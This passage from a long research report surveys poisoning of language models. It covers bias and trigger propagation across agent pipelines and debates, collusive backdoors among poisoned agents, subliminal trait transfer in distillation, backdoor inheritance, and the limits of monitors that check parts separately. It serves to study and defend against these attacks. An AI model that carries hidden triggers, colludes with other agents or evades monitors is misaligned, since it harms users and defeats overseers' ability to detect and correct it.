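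This calculation assumes that each later model passes on the bias it receives in full. More generally, suppose that a model which receives a shift of $x$ in the log-odds passes on $ax$, and adds 0.5 if it is poisoned itself. The borderline applicant's chance of approval then depends heavily on $a$:

| Value of $a$ | Only the first model poisoned | Only the last model poisoned | All three poisoned |
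|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 62% | 71% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 62% | 91% |

If $a$ is 0, the later models ignore what they receive and judge the original application, so only the last poison matters. If $a$ is above 1, later models amplify the bias. This could happen when a model drops a hedge, for example by changing "probably creditworthy" to "creditworthy".

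Double counting could also produce a very biased result. Suppose three clean models repeat the first model's biased remark, and the deciding model treats the repetitions as three independent opinions. The bias of 0.5 then counts as 1.5, and a single poisoned model raises the approval rate to 82%. So a very biased result from a pipeline with three poisoned models doesn't show that the second and third poisons had any effect.

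### Losing a signal on the way

Some attacks would need an exact signal to reach a later model, not just a general bias. In another invented illustration, a poisoned model writes a trigger phrase, and five clean models rewrite the message in turn before it reaches a model with a matching backdoor. If each step preserves the phrase with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it survives all five is

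$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

or 59%. After 20 steps it would be 12%.

An attacker can make up for such losses by sending the phrase repeatedly. If ten messages contain it and the losses are independent, the chance that at least one arrives intact is over 99.9%. But repetition doesn't help if one of the five models reliably drops the phrase as irrelevant.

A biased claim should travel further along a pipeline than a rare string of characters, because most planted claims survived rewriting in the web-page tests by Graf and colleagues, while gibberish did not.

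*BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that a trigger planted at one stage of an agent's work could last through several later steps, because the agent kept reusing its earlier plans, retrieved documents and tool results. This makes high survival rates plausible, but the steps all belonged to one agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well a signal passes between different models.

### What clean models do with a bad message

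A later model can correct an error only if it has something to check the error against. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested agents on passages about fictional subjects, so that they couldn't use what they already knew. It counted an error when an agent first answered a two-option question correctly, then switched to the wrong option after hearing from another agent.

In one setup, a coordinating agent could search the stored records with its own tools. In another, a coordinator with the same weights could only delegate the search to a weaker agent, whose report was the only evidence it received. A coordinator that sees only the report would have little chance of noticing if it were false, whether the other agent was mistaken or poisoned.

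*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found that agents sometimes discard false information completely. The agents ran on clean models and worked on computer security challenges. They could look up write-ups in a database, and one write-up contained a false claim. The claim misled the agents in many challenges, but in others they rejected it because the challenge's source code contradicted it.

A single malicious agent can mislead a group of agents that could outvote it. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) added an insider, a model that the attacker had trained to mislead the others. The attack reduced the share of questions that the benign agents answered correctly from 68.9% to 25.4%. In a separate game in which the agents had to reach a consensus, the insider remained effective when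 the number of benign agents rose from four to eight and the number of rounds from 10 to 50.

Of the experiments with one bad agent, this is the closest to weight poisoning, because the attacker trained the insider instead of just giving it a prompt. But the comparison did not include a second poisoned model, and a loss of 43.5 points from one insider leaves limited room for a second to make things worse. To look for a combined harm, researchers would need poisons that do little damage alone.

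The benign agents' training also matters. When the team trained them on attacks from an earlier version of the insider, their accuracy was 71.3% without an attack and 68.8% with one. How far an error spreads in the same debate format therefore depends on how easily the benign agents change their minds.

Attackers can also disrupt a debate without training any model. *MAD-Spear* (2025) used a prompt injection to exploit debating agents' tendency to conform. The attack reduced a debate system's accuracy on a set of questions about logical fallacies from 86.67% to 46.67%.

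*MADBench* (2026) suggests that a group's resistance depends on what the attacker wants. The attacker compromised some agents through their prompts or material they read. When the goal was a wrong answer, the attack succeeded 28.3% of the time. When the goal was an unauthorised action, the scores were 96 and 100 out of 100 on a separate measure of such actions. The group has to be persuaded to give a wrong answer, whereas one agent can presumably make a tool call without the others' agreement. Extending the debate from one round to three made little difference.

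If one poisoned agent can already send the email or delete the file, an attacker doesn't need a second. A second would matter more where the system requires agents to agree, or where one agent has the information and another has the authority to act on it.

### Several copies of one poisoned model

Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026) came closest to the missing experiment in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*. They fine-tuned a model to behave normally until it had evidence that enough other agents in its group were poisoned too. Each poisoned agent includes an ordinary-looking phrase in its messages. When a poisoned agent sees such phrases from a set number of other agents, it switches to the attacker's answer. The trigger comes from the other poisoned agents, so no user has to type it.

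In the main setup, eight agents answered a question, exchanged messages over three rounds and then voted. The clean agents ran a normally fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the poisoned agents ran copies of the poisoned version. The attacker's answer was always "None", which was wrong for every question.

When the team set the threshold at one other poisoned agent, the experiment amounted to a four-run test with two identical poisons. Because the poisons are identical, the version with one poisoned agent serves as both single-poison runs. The table shows the group's accuracy on 100 questions from each of six public question sets. The last column applies the interaction formula to the share of wrong answers.

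| Question set | No poisoned agents | One | Two | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 76% | 74% | 29% | 43 points |
| MMLU | 73% | 70% | 32% | 35 points |
| OBQA | 88% | 88% | 63% | 25 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 91% | 90% | 65% | 24 points |
| GSM8K | 84% | 85% | 72% | 14 points |
| StrategyQA | 71% | 72% | 69% | 4 points |

One poisoned agent made almost no difference, while two caused a large drop in accuracy on four of the six question sets. Each set had only 100 questions and each version was run once, so the interactions on GSM8K and StrategyQA could be due to chance. The interactions on the other four sets are too large to be explained that way.

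Two poisoned agents out of eight can't win a vote by themselves, so on CSQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the clean agents must often have changed their answers or split their votes after reading the poisoned agents' messages. On StrategyQA they mostly didn't, although the poisoned agents gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time. The poisons reliably activated each other on both datasets, but the damage depended on how the clean agents reacted.

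The paper's main results use a higher threshold of three other poisoned agents. With three poisoned agents in the group, each could detect only two others, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points of a clean group's. With four, accuracy fell to 0% or 1% on every question set.

That collapse overstates the attacker's control. Four of the eight agents are poisoned, so the vote is tied even if all four clean agents give the right answer, and a tie does not count as correct. The attacker's answer won outright on 85% of the CSQA questions but on only 15% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the GSM8K votes were tied.

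Xiao and colleagues also checked what the agents were responding to. Four of the phrases never produced the attacker's answer on the three sets they tested when a single agent sent them all, but phrases from four different agents produced it in at least 91% of cases. In another control, they kept four poisoned agents and varied only how many of the phrases were visible. The agents still switched to the attacker's answer at the threshold, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to the number of poisoned agents alone.

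The signal survived well in this setup because every agent could read every other agent's messages directly, with no rewriting in between. The poisoned agents included a phrase in 99.7% of their responses. When the team removed some of the connections between agents, fewer saw enough phrases to switch. A pipeline in which each model reads only a summary from the previous one would be a harder test.

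The attack also carried over to tasks in which agents choose software tools. On one benchmark, the poisoned agents used the attacker's chosen tool 5% of the time below the threshold and 75% of the time above it. On another, their use of the tool rose from 3% to 34%. The clean agents' choices mostly stayed the same. Here the messages activated the poisoned agents, which then did the harm themselves.

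Other models learned the behaviour less reliably. In a smaller test with 20 questions per set, poisoned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B gave the attacker's answer about as often below the threshold (41%) as above it (38%). Poisoned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave it 23% of the time below the threshold and 98% of the time above it.

These results show that poisoned agents exchanging only text can together cause a harm that one does not cause alone. They don't show that separately poisoned models can do so, because all the poisoned agents came from one round of training and had learned the same phrases and the same rule. In supply-chain terms, the operator used one poisoned component several times.

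*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* notes that a system may run several agents on the same fine-tuned checkpoint. An attacker who poisons a popular checkpoint could therefore rely on copies of it exchanging text, without having to persuade anyone to install two matching poisoned models.

### Combining models that nobody poisoned

Models can be combined to cause harm even if none of them is poisoned. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who divides a harmful task between two models. A capable model with good safety training handles the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model that refuses less handles the easy parts that are openly harmful. These combinations produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

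The attacker used both models as their developers had released them. The attacker also planned the split and carried the text from one model to the other, so the models did not have to recognise or respond to each other. In a pipeline of poisoned models, that plan would have to be built into the poison or the pipeline's design. The experiment is strong evidence against judging a system by testing each of its models separately, but it shows little about whether two poisons would strengthen each other.

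Messages can also mislead without containing anything false. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes groups of agents that select and spread true evidence to make a reader believe something untrue. It assumes a roughly Bayesian reader, who raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis according to how well each piece of evidence seems to fit it. The attack succeeds if every piece is true and the reader still judges the invented explanation more probable than the real one.

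For example, suppose an analyst model puts the chance that Tarnwick Mills, the fictitious company from earlier, is committing fraud at 10%. It then receives reports that a director has sold shares and that a regulator has visited the mill. Both reports are true but have innocent explanations. The director was buying a house, and the regulator visits every mill each year. If the analyst also receives these explanations, its estimate should stay at 10%. Suppose that each report without its explanation doubles the odds of fraud. One missing explanation then raises the estimate to 18%, and two raise it to 31%.

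Two poisoned summarisers could have this effect if each left out one of the explanations. A fact-checker would find no false sentence in either summary. As in the loan illustration, though, the combined effect would mostly be the sum of the two separate effects, with an interaction of only about 4 points in these invented numbers.

In *Lying with Truths*, agents promote a false conclusion by choosing which true statements to share, so the attack doesn't require poisoned models. The paper distinguishes explicit colluders, which promote the conclusion deliberately, from implicit colluders, which accept it as true and repeat it. A clean model can therefore become part of the attack. This is a form of the amplification described above, because a later reader may mistake the repeated conclusion for independent confirmation.

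*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies the same effect with posts about real events. It treats as separate questions whether each post is true, what conclusion the posts support together, and whether the analyst model accepts that conclusion. It also includes true conclusions as controls, because otherwise a model that rejected everything would appear perfectly resistant. A test of poisoned summarisers would need to separate the same three questions, because checking only whether each message is true would miss the harm.

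Two other attacks resemble poisoned models working together but don't change the models' weights. In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) divided a backdoor into parts that they placed in the agents' tools, and the parts took effect only when several agents worked together. Xiao and colleagues also mention prompt infections, in which instructions spread from agent to agent through their messages.

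### The missing experiment

Researchers have shown that poisoning can slant what a model writes and that slanted messages can mislead other models, but these results don't show that a second poison adds to the first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* applies the same reasoning to a larger scenario, in which a later message activates dormant instructions in many agents and they destroy data and backups. Researchers had demonstrated the separate steps, but the paper found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that completed all of them.

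A direct test would start with two models that researchers had poisoned in separate training runs, preferably from different base models so that they weren't near-copies. One could summarise documents and the other make decisions from the summaries. The researchers would put this pipeline through the four runs and count harmful decisions. With 1,000 cases in each of the four runs and success rates near 50%, the estimate of the interaction would be uncertain by about ±6 percentage points, before allowing for differences between training runs.

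As a further control, the team could save the poisoned summariser's messages, have a clean model or a person write messages with the same content, and give those to the poisoned decision model. If the harm stayed the same, the decision model would be responding to the content, and anyone who could write such a message could cause the harm. The summariser's poison would then be one way of delivering a prompt injection or a trigger. If the harm disappeared, something specific to the summariser's wording would be acting as a signal.

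The experiment should also vary how much the two attackers know about each other. A single attacker who trained two different models to use and recognise the same phrases would probably succeed. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the agents influenced one another only through text, which a different model could also learn to write and recognise.

Independent attackers are unlikely to choose matching phrases, but they could slant their models in the same direction on the same subject. The loan illustration fits this case better. The biases would probably add up if later models passed them on, and shrink if those models could check the original documents.

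## Can poison spread from one model to others?

Poison can spread when developers train new models on the output of a poisoned one. It can also reach several models at once if developers train them on the same poisoned source.

Messages between agents, by contrast, affect an agent only while the messages, or notes based on them, remain in its prompt. An investigator can tell the two kinds of influence apart by giving a fresh copy of the model only the test question. Temporary influence can become permanent, though, if a developer trains a model on the agents' messages.

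### Teachers and students

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, usually to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Text distillation trains the student on the teacher's written answers. Logit distillation trains it to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. For example, the teacher might give "good" a probability of 70% and "excellent" 25%. Its written answer would show only the word it chose, while logit distillation would train the student on both probabilities. Logit distillation can therefore pass on tendencies that rarely appear in the teacher's text.

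Poison can pass to a student model through training examples that visibly contain it. If the poisoned summariser from earlier wrote training examples for another company, some of them would praise Tarnwick Mills, and a reviewer could find those by searching for the name. In subliminal learning, the examples would contain no visible sign of the poison, so a reviewer would have nothing to search for.

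### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names cats.

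*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that, in the best-known case, this raised a model's preference for owls by about 48 percentage points. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the teachers' answers, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour, and they found the effect with computer code and with written-out reasoning instead of numbers.

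Students of a teacher without the trait did not acquire it, so training on numbers was not enough to cause the change. Shuffling the numbers within the answers removed the effect, so the signal depended on their order.

The spread of a preference depended mostly on the starting model. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 passed its preference to students with the same base, but not to a student based on Qwen. Vo and colleagues note that transmission required the two models to share a base or behave very much alike.

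### Why would numbers carry a preference?

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The teacher's outputs on number prompts then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains how much each output responds to each weight.

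The student now takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its number outputs and the teacher's. This changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. Multiplying this change by the teacher's gives

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction if the new trait has affected the teacher's number outputs at all. If the teacher acquired the trait through a small gradient step, this movement brings the student slightly closer to the trait.

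A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's liking for owls from numbers alone. The model's liking for owls is $a$, and its number output is $3a + b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.3. A student trained by gradient descent to match that rise changes $a$ three times as much as $b$, so its $a$ rises by 0.09, or 90% of the teacher's increase, and its $b$ by 0.03. In a differently built student, whose number output is $-3a + b$, matching the same rise would lower $a$ by 0.09, so the student would like owls less.

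The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether a student model picks up a teacher model's ability over a full training run. Both models were small networks for recognising handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% by chance.

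The student's updates pointed very slightly in the direction of learning digits at 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, the student's digit accuracy fell to 10%, but it matched the teacher's extra outputs equally well. This is good evidence that this slight alignment caused the transfer, at least in a small network.

### A fragile effect

In language models, subliminal learning depends on training details that the theorem does not cover. Nief and colleagues trained adapters of different ranks, where a higher rank allows more complex changes to the weights. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

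*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no effect from full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo models either. Adam, a common algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, reliably produced the effect, but plain gradient descent did not. The theorem is about plain gradient steps, so it can't fully explain the effect. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the original GPT results also depended on adapters.

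The acquired preference can also largely disappear when the prompt changes. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). At rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model named them in 8.9%. The default prompt had in effect become a trigger, and most users of the model would set it off.

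A teacher model can also pass on a behaviour together with its trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time after a female name, and never after a male name or no name. The rate for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

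That result came from logit distillation on 90,000 sequences, which the team selected as the most characteristic of the teacher. Text distillation took 4.5 million sequences to peak at 17.0%. In a separate experiment, number sequences from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game raised the students' cheating rate to 58.3%, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

A poisoned model could affect a student by grading its outputs, even if it wrote none of the student's training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained on its own outputs, and a judge model with a hidden trait only scored them. The student still picked up the trait, and removing the difference between this judge's scores and another's stopped the transfer.

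### Filtering, paraphrasing and a different base model

Using a teacher from another model family blocks most transfer through numbers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, about the same as without the training.

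Ordinary prose is harder to make safe. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to admire a certain person, country or religion and to answer general questions very briefly. They removed every answer that referred to the subject or showed detectable approval of it, then fine-tuned models from several families on the rest. When the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 and the subject was Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers to questions about its favourite in a relevant category. Llama-3.1-8B named him in 74% and Gemma 4 in 6%. Models trained on answers from a neutral teacher never named him.

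The team then gave a filtering model a full description of the attack. The model flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and removing them did not stop the transfer. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more. It lowered the rate for Reagan from 80% to 60% for GPT-4.1, and from 78% to 24% for GPT-4.1 mini. The team calls the reductions marginal, but the drop for GPT-4.1 mini is substantial.

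Draganov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that prose may carry a trait across model families because its wording hints at the trait. One answer that the filter caught, from a teacher made to admire the United Kingdom, used the British term "bin liners". Subtler word choices could get past the filter and still affect different models, which will have learned many of the same associations from similar text. If this explanation is right, the filters are missing faint hints, and prose passes on traits through a different mechanism from numbers, which work only between closely related models.

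This poison also needed a large share of the data. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well on Gemma 3 as 4,000 among 10,000, and both are 40% of the dataset. That fits the toy model of the summariser, in which every clean example counteracts a bias that has no trigger. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, so the results apply best to a developer who gets a whole dataset from one bad teacher.

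Even a filter that removes every bad example could leave a signal behind. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes training student models on records of an agent's work after removing the unsafe ones. In three cases, the filter discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's records, leaving examples for 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 tasks. The selection of remaining tasks might itself have influenced the student, although the researchers could not confirm this.

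Other defences need advance knowledge or extra data. With inoculation prompting, the developer takes the instruction that gave the teacher its trait and adds it to the student's training examples, so the developer must know what the trait is. Consensus decoding combines models trained on several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits that come from a minority of them. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), consensus decoding keeps a trait from appearing in answers but doesn't prevent the individual models from learning it.

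### Ten generations

A trait can also pass down a chain in which each student becomes the next teacher. Vo and colleagues started with Qwen models fine-tuned to prefer owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on number sequences from the previous generation. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after the first step and to 21.1% by the tenth generation. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

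After the large initial loss, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous one's rate ($55.6\% \times 0.9^9 \approx 21.5\%$). This figure probably overstates how well a typical trait would last, because the team ran only three chains and chose two of the starting teachers for having more answers that passed the number filter. The filter removed about 98% of the answers from each of two other teachers, out of eight examined, leaving very little to train a student on.

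With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every test prompt. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model's activity, the original model began to mention owls with the empty system prompt. Testing behaviour under one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that the next student might still acquire.

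### Backdoors in distilled models

Ordinary backdoors mostly disappear in distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. Their triggers rarely occur in clean prompts, so the student has little chance to learn their effect. An attacker can get around this by building a trigger from words that are common separately but rarely occur together. Each word alone slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities, and logit distillation transfers those shifts to the student. These backdoors reached success rates of up to about 60% in students.

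Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, planted a similar trigger that made teachers refuse requests, and compared distillation from the teachers' text with distillation from their logits. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, used no trigger phrase. They planted biased answers, such as advertisements, in 25 of a teacher's fine-tuning examples for one kind of task, which the distillation data also included.

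| Experiment | Student's training | Teacher's success rate | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues, existing triggers | Logits, clean prompts | 10.3–93.3% | 0.7–5.7% |
| Mansurov and colleagues, common-word trigger | Text, clean prompts | 99–100% | 0–3% |
| Mansurov and colleagues, common-word trigger | Logits, clean prompts | 99–100% | 19–85.5% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, female names | Logits, number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% |
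| Chaudhari and colleagues, one kind of task | Answers that included the task | 69.4% | 76.9% |

The rates measure different behaviours, but the pattern is fairly clear. A planted behaviour passes easily from teacher to student if the distillation prompts trigger it in the teacher. Otherwise, the student usually needs the teacher's probabilities to learn it.

A backdoored student model may have learned its backdoor from the training data rather than inherited it from its teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 150 of 3,000 distillation prompts. They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and a planted refusal for the triggered ones. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, these Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples alone and refused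 87% to 93% of triggered requests.

The smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, refused about 10% of the time without a teacher. Training on the teacher's text raised this to 62%, and adding the teacher's probabilities raised it to 95%. The triggered examples were the same in the text and no-teacher runs, so the increase to 62% came from the teacher's 2,850 clean answers. These may have been easier for a related model to learn from than human writing. Answers from an unpoisoned teacher might have helped just as much, so the increase is not clear evidence that two poisoned components worked together.

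### Poison in synthetic data

Developers also use models to generate training data without trying to copy a particular teacher. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that existing attacks rarely spread through such data. Less than 0.1% of the text from the poisoned models contained the planted material, because few of the prompts touched the poisoned subject. An attacker can't solve this by poisoning the first model more heavily, because the next developer chooses the prompts.

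However, a small share of a large dataset can still be many prompts. One of the datasets they examined had 939,343 prompts, of which 0.09% were relevant to a planted subject. A developer who sent every prompt in it to a poisoned model could get about 845 relevant answers. That is more than three times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, although the two kinds of poison are not directly comparable.

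Liang and colleagues then designed poison to spread by attaching the planted material to ordinary answers on other subjects. The poisoned model reproduced this material in response to clean prompts, and attacks on the next model became about as successful as those on the first. The poison is also easier to notice, because it appears in answers to unrelated questions.

### The same source in several models

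A poisoned public dataset can affect several developers even if they never use one another's models. Draganov and colleagues showed this in the laboratory by training models from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute on the same poisoned data. In one version, they planted a backdoor that made the models mention Catholicism favourably more often when a prompt referred to Reagan. All four models they trained acquired the backdoor.

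Public benchmarks often end up in training data by accident. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects results from contamination tests that found signs of the translation benchmark FLORES in all seven models checked, which are in public use and come from Meta, Mistral, Google and Cohere. One public source can evidently reach several companies' models, although FLORES, unlike poison, was not designed to change what a model does.

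There seems to be no confirmed case of a single poisoned source changing released models from several developers. Such a case would be hard to prove, because most developers keep their training data secret. NewsGuard's audit of chatbots and the Pravda network could not separate the effects of training from those of web search, so it doesn't confirm such a case.

### Failing at the same time

Shared poison weakens any safeguard that relies on one model to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two models check the same articles, and each misses 1% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, both miss

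$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. If they fail on the same articles, both miss 1%, which is 100 times as many. Out of a million false articles, 10,000 would get past both checks instead of 100.

Even a partial overlap in the errors two models miss can greatly increase the share that both miss. If each model misses a share $p$ of errors and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss a share $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, both miss about 0.11% of errors, about 11 times the rate if their misses were independent.

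The same calculation applies to how poison gets into training data. Graf and colleagues found that about 2.4% of attempts to post a comment on a random page would put it into the extracted plain text, and that 5.5% of pages passed the filters. If two developers used the same extracted text but filtered it independently, a comment would reach both training sets about once in 13,500 attempts. The rate would be once in 740 if they also used identical filters, and once in 550,000 if they collected their data completely independently.

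A common trigger can make such failures happen at the same time. If three models from different companies each malfunction on one day a year, and the days are random and independent, the chance that all three days coincide in a given year is $1/365^2$, or about 1 in 133,000. If the same poisoned source gave all three models a backdoor triggered by one date, they malfunction together every year. The models don't need to communicate, but each must be able to read the date, for example because its operator's software adds it to the prompt. A major news event or a widely used phrase could also be the trigger.

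This could produce a combined harm, much as in the earlier example of a bank that adds up two models' risk scores. Suppose the bank instead releases large payments only if two models from different developers approve them, and both have learned from a poisoned source to approve everything after a certain date. In an idealised four-run test after that date, fraud succeeds 100% of the time when both models are poisoned and 0% of the time in the other three runs.

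## What can the operator of several models check?

An operator who assembles a system from several components can test each one on arrival, test the finished system, or restrict what the system can do. Testing on arrival is the easiest to organise, because the operator can accept or reject each supplier's component separately, but it is less reliable the more a poisoned component resembles a clean one.

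### The limit on testing parts separately

Suppose a tester examines one part and records an observation $o$, which could be the part's answers to 1,000 prompts or a set of measurements of its weights. Let $P(o)$ be the probability of that observation if the part is clean, and $Q(o)$ its probability if the part is poisoned. The total variation distance between clean and poisoned parts is

$$D = \sum_{o\,:\,Q(o)>P(o)} \bigl(Q(o)-P(o)\bigr).$$

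$D$ is 0 if clean and poisoned parts produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one.

A detector flags each observation with some probability $\varphi(o)$ between 0 and 1. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned parts it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean parts it flags. The difference between them is

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_o \varphi(o)\bigl(Q(o)-P(o)\bigr) \le D.$$

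The sum is largest, and equals $D$, when the detector flags exactly the observations that are more probable for a poisoned part than for a clean one. If $D$ is 0.02 and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of clean parts, the detector catches at most 7% of poisoned parts. If 10 of 1,000 adapters are poisoned, it would raise about 50 false alarms and catch less than one poisoned adapter on average.

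*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves this bound for groups of agents, where each part is a message or a tool's output. The proof applies to any detector, however large or well trained. A tester can get past the limit only by observing something other than the model's answers, such as its weights, for which $D$ may be larger.

Combining separate alarms doesn't help much. Suppose an operator checks each of a system's ten parts, with the error and detection rates above, and rejects the system if any check raises an alarm. If the alarms are independent, the operator rejects $1-0.95^{10} = 40\%$ of clean systems and at most $1-0.93^{10} = 52\%$ of systems in which all ten parts are poisoned.

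Testing the parts together can reveal much more than testing each one alone, because $D$ may be large for the whole set even when it is zero for each part, as in the earlier example of a secret split by XOR. Suppose two adapters each move the same ten weights up or down. In clean pairs, the directions are random and independent. In poisoned pairs, each adapter's directions also look random, but they always match the other adapter's. An operator can tell the cases apart only by comparing the two adapters, which works because a clean pair matches on all ten weights with a probability of just 1 in 1,024.

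The tester still has to know which relationship to look for. In experiments by Hu and Wang, detection worked again only when the monitor could examine the assembled result in a readable form.

### Catching a divided attack during a run

In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured how early an operator could notice such an attack. They rebuilt *Collaborative Shadows*, in which Zhu and colleagues hid the parts of a backdoor in agents' tools. The models were not poisoned. In each run, a manager agent divided a task among three other agents, whose tools could return up to four planted pieces. After the agents finished, a separate program collected the pieces and ran the result if all four had arrived.

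The team recorded 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps each, with five open models of 3 to 35 billion parameters. The agents either searched a database or used weather, news and geography services. The team then used a classifier to estimate at each step, from simple statistics of the text so far, whether the attack would succeed.

| Kind of run | Number of runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No planted piece appeared | 1,101 | 1.1% |
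| Pieces appeared but the attack failed | 553 | about 80% |
| The attack succeeded | 428 | 99.5% |

The 80% follows from the team's false-alarm rate of 27.6% across all 1,654 runs in which no attack succeeded. Most of those alarms were for runs that someone had tampered with, which an operator would want to know about. The 1.1% is a better guide to how often the detector would interrupt normal use. With 10,000 clean runs a day, it would interrupt about 110.

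In the successful attacks, the alarm went off with a median of 12 steps left in the run. It almost never went off before the first planted piece arrived, when there was nothing to detect. The early warning is useful here because the pieces do nothing until the run has ended, and the operator has a control outside the agents that can stop the run before then. An attack that acted as soon as the last piece arrived would leave less time to stop it.

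The planted pieces in the main experiment were each easy to recognise, so the bound on separate tests made little difference. Detectors that looked only at the current step caught 93.7% to 100% of successful attacks, at about the same false-alarm rate. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues made the pieces less conspicuous, detection rates fell to between 30.4% and 77.8%, depending on the detector.

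The detectors also had trouble with unfamiliar tools. A detector trained on the weather, news and geography runs caught none of the attacks in the database runs. It still tended to give attacked runs higher scores, but its alarm threshold was wrong for the new text, so an operator would have to set the threshold using records from the system in use.

General-purpose safety monitors did worse. A language model asked to judge the records flagged 1.2% of the successful attacks, while a specialised safety model flagged 91.8% of all runs, including clean ones. The agents behaved normally throughout, so these monitors had little misbehaviour to find.

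None of this shows that an operator could detect poisoned models that exchange ordinary text. Fernandez Arias and colleagues point out that a model backdoored through fine-tuning may leave no such trace in the record of a run.

### Records of data and weights

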